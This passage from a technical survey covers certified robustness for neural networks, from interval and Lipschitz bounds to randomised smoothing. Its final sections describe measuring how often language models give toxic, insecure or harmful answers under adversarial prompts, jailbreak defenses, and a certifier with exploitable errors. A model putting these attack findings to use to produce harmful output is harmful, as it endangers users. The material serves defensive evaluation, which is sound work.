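Certified training lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and doubled the share of sentences certified against six replacements. Interval bounds were almost useless on the ordinarily trained network, but nearly as good as affine bounds after certified training. The interval results don't depend on the number of replacements, presumably because interval bounds let every word change at once.

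The loss of accuracy is much larger for images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the best convolutional network that Xu and colleagues trained classified 46.3% of the test images correctly, and 33.4% were certified. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and changes of only 1/255, accuracy was 16.2% and certified accuracy was 8.7%. Loose bounds explain little of the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, because only 35.7% of the images were still classified correctly under an attack, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most 2.3 percentage points more. Training made the network easy to verify but much less accurate.

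Training also takes longer. With K classes, there are K − 1 margins to bound at every step. Xu and colleagues avoided bounding each margin by treating the loss as the network's output and bounding that single number. Training then took about three to five times as long as ordinary training, even with 200 classes. When they bounded each class separately, training the 200-class networks ran out of memory.

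In November 2026, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* applied certified training to sequence models without attention. These models, such as Mamba, update a state of fixed size after each token. Each entry of the state follows

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + u_t,

where a_t lies between 0 and 1 and both a_t and u_t depend on the recent input. Suppose a_t is always 0.9 and u_t can vary by 0.1 in either direction. The half-width of the interval for h is 0.1 after one token, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three, and it never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, however long the text is.

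This works because no step mixes the entries of the state. If each step instead replaced h₁ and h₂ with 0.6(h₁ + h₂) and 0.6(h₂ − h₁), the true state would shrink by 15% per step, but the intervals would widen by 20%. After 20 steps, the state would be 4% of its original size and the intervals would be 38 times wider.

The study uses such limits to certify a prediction about a document preceded by any number of copies of a passage, each perturbed differently. The computation needed for the certificate doesn't grow with the number of copies. On one task, small models of a simple type called minGRU, trained with this certificate as part of the loss, kept more than 80% accuracy in every training run. Mamba models fell below 78% in two of three runs. A transformer can't use the same shortcut directly, because each new token adds another key and value instead of updating a state of fixed size.

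### Lipschitz bounds

A certificate can also come from a limit on how fast the scores change. A network F that maps an input to a vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ₂ norm if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′.

Suppose the input moves by δ and the score vector changes by Δ, so that ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂. The lead of class y over class k changes by Δ_y − Δ_k. This is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has a 1 for y, a −1 for k and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead can fall by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. A network with margin m at x therefore keeps its prediction for every change smaller than

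m/(√2·L).

With a margin of 1.2, the certified radius is 0.85 if L = 1 and 0.085 if L = 10. Once L is known, certifying an input takes one ordinary run of the network to compute the margin.

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness without the Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 classifiers on one image. An ordinary convolutional network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin drops to zero at a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

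The simplest bound on L multiplies the constants of the layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. The product can be a very loose bound. One layer might double x₁ and halve x₂, and the next might do the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

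Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they preserve every length. The layer from the first interval example, which computes the sum and difference of two numbers, is an orthogonal matrix times √2. Ten such layers stretch every vector by exactly (√2)¹⁰ = 32, which is also the product of their constants, whereas intervals gave ranges 32 times too wide for the same layers.

### A billion parameters without attention

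*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices to build image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters and L = 1. In place of attention, each block multiplies the token vectors by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of their entries to neighbouring positions, and multiplies by the matrix's transpose. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances too. The nonlinear function takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged.

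On ImageNet, a 2-billion-parameter model trained for an ℓ₂ radius of 36/255 classified 57.0% of the images correctly and had 41.2% certified. A second model of the same size, trained for radius 1, classified 41.0% correctly and had 22.4% certified. For comparison, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* gives 88.6% accuracy for BEiT-large, an ordinary pre-trained vision transformer.

The CIFAR-10 results allow a rough comparison with the transformers in VNN-COMP. The competition lets each of the 3,072 pixel values change by at most 1/255, so the whole change has an ℓ₂ length of at most √3,072/255, or about 55/255. A certificate for radius 72/255 therefore covers every change the competition allows. At that radius, the largest CIFAR-10 model that Hu and colleagues trained, with 512 million parameters and extra synthetic training images, was certified on 68.6% of the test images. The two competition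 transformers classify a smaller share correctly even when the images are unchanged. But the method requires training a special network from scratch, so it can't certify an existing transformer.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

The obstacle is the product of queries and keys, not the softmax function. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the attention weights never change by more than half as much as the scores, in any ℓp norm. Measurements on vision transformers with up to 632 million parameters stayed within this limit.

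Take three tokens with one-dimensional vectors t, R and −R, and let every query, key and value equal the token itself. The first token's scores are t², tR and −tR, so its output is

(t·e^(t²) + R·e^(tR) − R·e^(−tR)) / (e^(t²) + e^(tR) + e^(−tR)).

At t = 0, the three weights are equal and the output is 0. Near t = 0, the output changes (2R² + 1)/3 times as fast as t. That factor is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be as large as we like, no single L works for all inputs.

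One remedy is to change the attention score from qk to the negative squared distance, −(q − k)². In the example, the tokens at R and −R then get weights proportional to e^(−R²) at t = 0, so distant tokens have almost no influence. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the resulting constant no longer depends on the size of the inputs, but its bound grows with the number of tokens n as √n·log n. Going from 32 tokens to 128 makes that bound 2.8 times larger.

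LipsFormer, a transformer design from 2023, changes more parts. It computes scores from the angle between query and key, weights the residual connections, and removes the division from layer normalisation. Brau and colleagues explain that this division has the same kind of problem as the dot product, because its sensitivity grows without limit as a token's variance approaches zero.

Another response is to bound the sensitivity only near a given input. In the example, the slope is large because the weights are spread over tokens that are far apart. If one token had nearly all the weight, the slope would be small. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound that depends on the attention weights in this way. But a certificate requires a bound that holds throughout the region, so the verifier must again bound how far the attention weights can move.

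### How large the constants become

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the size of every weight matrix throughout training. They also divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, removed layer normalisation, and changed the residual connections. An ordinary residual connection computes x + block(x). Even if the block has constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, and 24 such connections in a row give 2²⁴, or about 17 million. With N layers, they used

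((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

which keeps the constant at 1 as long as the block's constant is at most 1.

A small model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, had a constant below 2 and a lower loss than a standard baseline, which may not have been well tuned. Results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of internet text:

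| Model | Bound on L | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | 39.4% |
| Weight limit 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer, no weight limit | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Weight limit 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Weight limit 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the baseline. With L = 10²⁶⁴ and a margin of 10, the certified radius would be around 10⁻²⁶³. Double-precision numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so such a certificate covers only the original input.

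The model is probably far less sensitive than this bound suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. The bound has to cover the largest token vectors that the weight limits permit. Larger vectors raise each attention layer's constant, and these constants multiply across layers. Newhouse and colleagues could keep the bound low only by making the weights so small that the model predicted poorly.

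Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, but they report progress on text with other architectures. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure distance as the number of edits, so one run of a network certifies it against a number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

If L is too low, the certified radius is too large. For example, an L that is 20% too low gives a radius that is 25% too large. This can happen because a common way to estimate how far a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier of this type and found exploitable errors in an existing implementation. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded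 on more images than that percentage allows.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a certificate for a network of any design by changing how the network is used. The smoothed classifier runs the original classifier on many copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and returns the most common answer.

Let p be the probability that the original classifier returns class a for a noisy copy of x, and suppose p is greater than ½. If the input moves by δ, the noisy copies move with it, and p can fall. To bound how far it can fall, we have to assume the worst arrangement of the original classifier's answers, because we know nothing about the classifier except p.

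Moving the centre of the noise by δ makes points in the direction of δ more likely and points on the opposite side less likely. The ratio of the new probability density to the old one rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary that lies in the direction of δ, at right angles to it, with class a returned everywhere on x's side and nowhere beyond. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, makes this precise.) Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For x's side to have probability p before the move, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the probability is

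Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) = 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give the general theorem, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. It also uses the probability p_b of the second most likely class:

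R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

Replacing p_b with its largest possible value, 1 − p, gives the shorter formula.

The result is another Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any original classifier. The noise limits sensitivity, whereas the previous approach relied on the weights and architecture to do so.

### What the certificate costs

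For a large network nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from samples. Suppose all n noisy copies get the same answer. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. To keep the chance of a false certificate at or below 0.1%, we can therefore use p = 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the radii are:

| Runs, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
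|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Certifying a large radius takes many runs, even when every run gives the same answer. Large images need large radii because small changes to many values add up. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by 1/255, the change has an ℓ₂ length of 1.52. Certifying that radius takes 10,000 runs in this example, and 1,000 aren't enough.

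The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier. The original may still give a different answer for a single input within the radius, so users are protected only if the deployed system also adds noise and takes a vote. The certificates are also statistical, and a 0.1% chance of error for each image could mean about ten false certificates among 10,000.

Noise also lowers accuracy, because most classifiers handle very noisy images badly. One can train the classifier on noisy images or remove the noise before classifying. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues removed the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and could then use an existing classifier unchanged. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together form a classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this set-up with BEiT-large on 250 ImageNet images and noise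 levels from 1 to 2, so the approach can be used on a full-sized vision transformer.

The denoiser can also introduce errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the denoised images lie further from the originals as σ grows, so they differ more from the images the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise that misleads the classifier most after denoising, trained the classifier on the resulting images, and reported higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

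*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that language models need a different kind of noise, because Gaussian noise isn't well defined on tokens, which come from a finite vocabulary. One alternative is to replace random words with a mask symbol. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each run leaves a random two unmasked. If an attacker changes one word, that word is visible in only a tenth of the runs, so the probability of any answer can change by at most 0.1. The majority answer is then safe if its probability was above 0.6. If the attacker changes five words, at least one of them is visible in 45% of the runs, so the answer needs a probability above 0.95, and the classifier has to reach that level of agreement while seeing only two words per run.

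*CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to large language models. It first filters the text to keep its core meaning, then calculates the certified radius on the filtered text, so the radius doesn't directly count changes to the text the user typed.

### Bounding what a language model is likely to write

The three approaches above certify that a classifier's answer stays the same. A language model that generates text assigns a probability to every possible response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the total probability of responses with a given property, for a fixed prompt. A separate program, such as a toxicity classifier, decides whether a finished response has the property.

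The method builds a tree of possible responses, starting from the empty response, and bounds the probability that a response passes a check. The bounds start at 0 and 1. Each run of the model on a partial response gives the probability of every next token. At each step, the program takes the most probable unresolved response. If that response is finished, the program checks it. Otherwise, the program runs the model once to extend it. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished responses that pass, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that fail.

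Suppose that, of the finished responses the program has found, those that pass have a total probability of 0.5 and those that fail have a total of 0.2. The probability of an acceptable response then lies between 0.5 and 0.8, because the responses that make up the remaining 0.3 could pass or fail. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if this probability is at least 0.9 and risky otherwise, so the program can already certify this prompt as risky.

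These bounds are sound without any relaxation of attention or softmax. The program needs only the model's next-token probabilities, which is why it works with models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each of two tasks, the researchers tested 300 prompts that combined a request with adversarial instructions. Responses could have up to 32 tokens:

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
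|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes on average. With 32 prompts running at once, all 300 took less than 25 minutes on one graphics card, or on two cards for the largest model. On toxicity, the method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that draws random responses and adds up their probabilities. Random sampling often repeats a response it has already counted, which adds nothing to the bounds.

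Between 40% and 54% of the code prompts stayed undecided, even with such short responses. The number of likely partial responses grows with length, so longer responses are harder to decide. A "safe" verdict still allows a failure probability of up to 10% and depends on how the checking program defines "toxic" or "insecure".

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, look for much rarer failures. Their method also searches the tree of responses, but it favours branches where the model's internal values resemble those for known harmful answers. This resemblance only guides the search. Every harmful response found adds its exact probability to the lower bound, so the bound is sound even if the resemblance is a poor guide.

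They tested Phi-4 and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for dangerous instructions, and any response that named one of three listed chemicals counted as harmful. After generating 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling had found no harmful response, which placed the probability of one only between 0 and 0.052, with 95% confidence. The guided search proved a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one response in 2.4 million. Such a bound can show that a model is capable of a harmful answer, but showing that a prompt is safe requires an upper bound.

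Both methods hold the prompt fixed. Changing one word changes all the probabilities in the tree, so the old bounds no longer apply. Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by drawing prompts at random from a chosen distribution. In a third task, on whether models reveal private email addresses, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in that distribution are risky for each of the five models. This result bounds how common risky prompts are, but it can't rule out a risky prompt among those they didn't draw.

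Proving robustness to every variant of a prompt would require a bound for each variant. For a small classifier, a single zonotope can enclose 9.8 million synonym variants. Checking that many at 300 prompts per 25 minutes would take about a year and a half.
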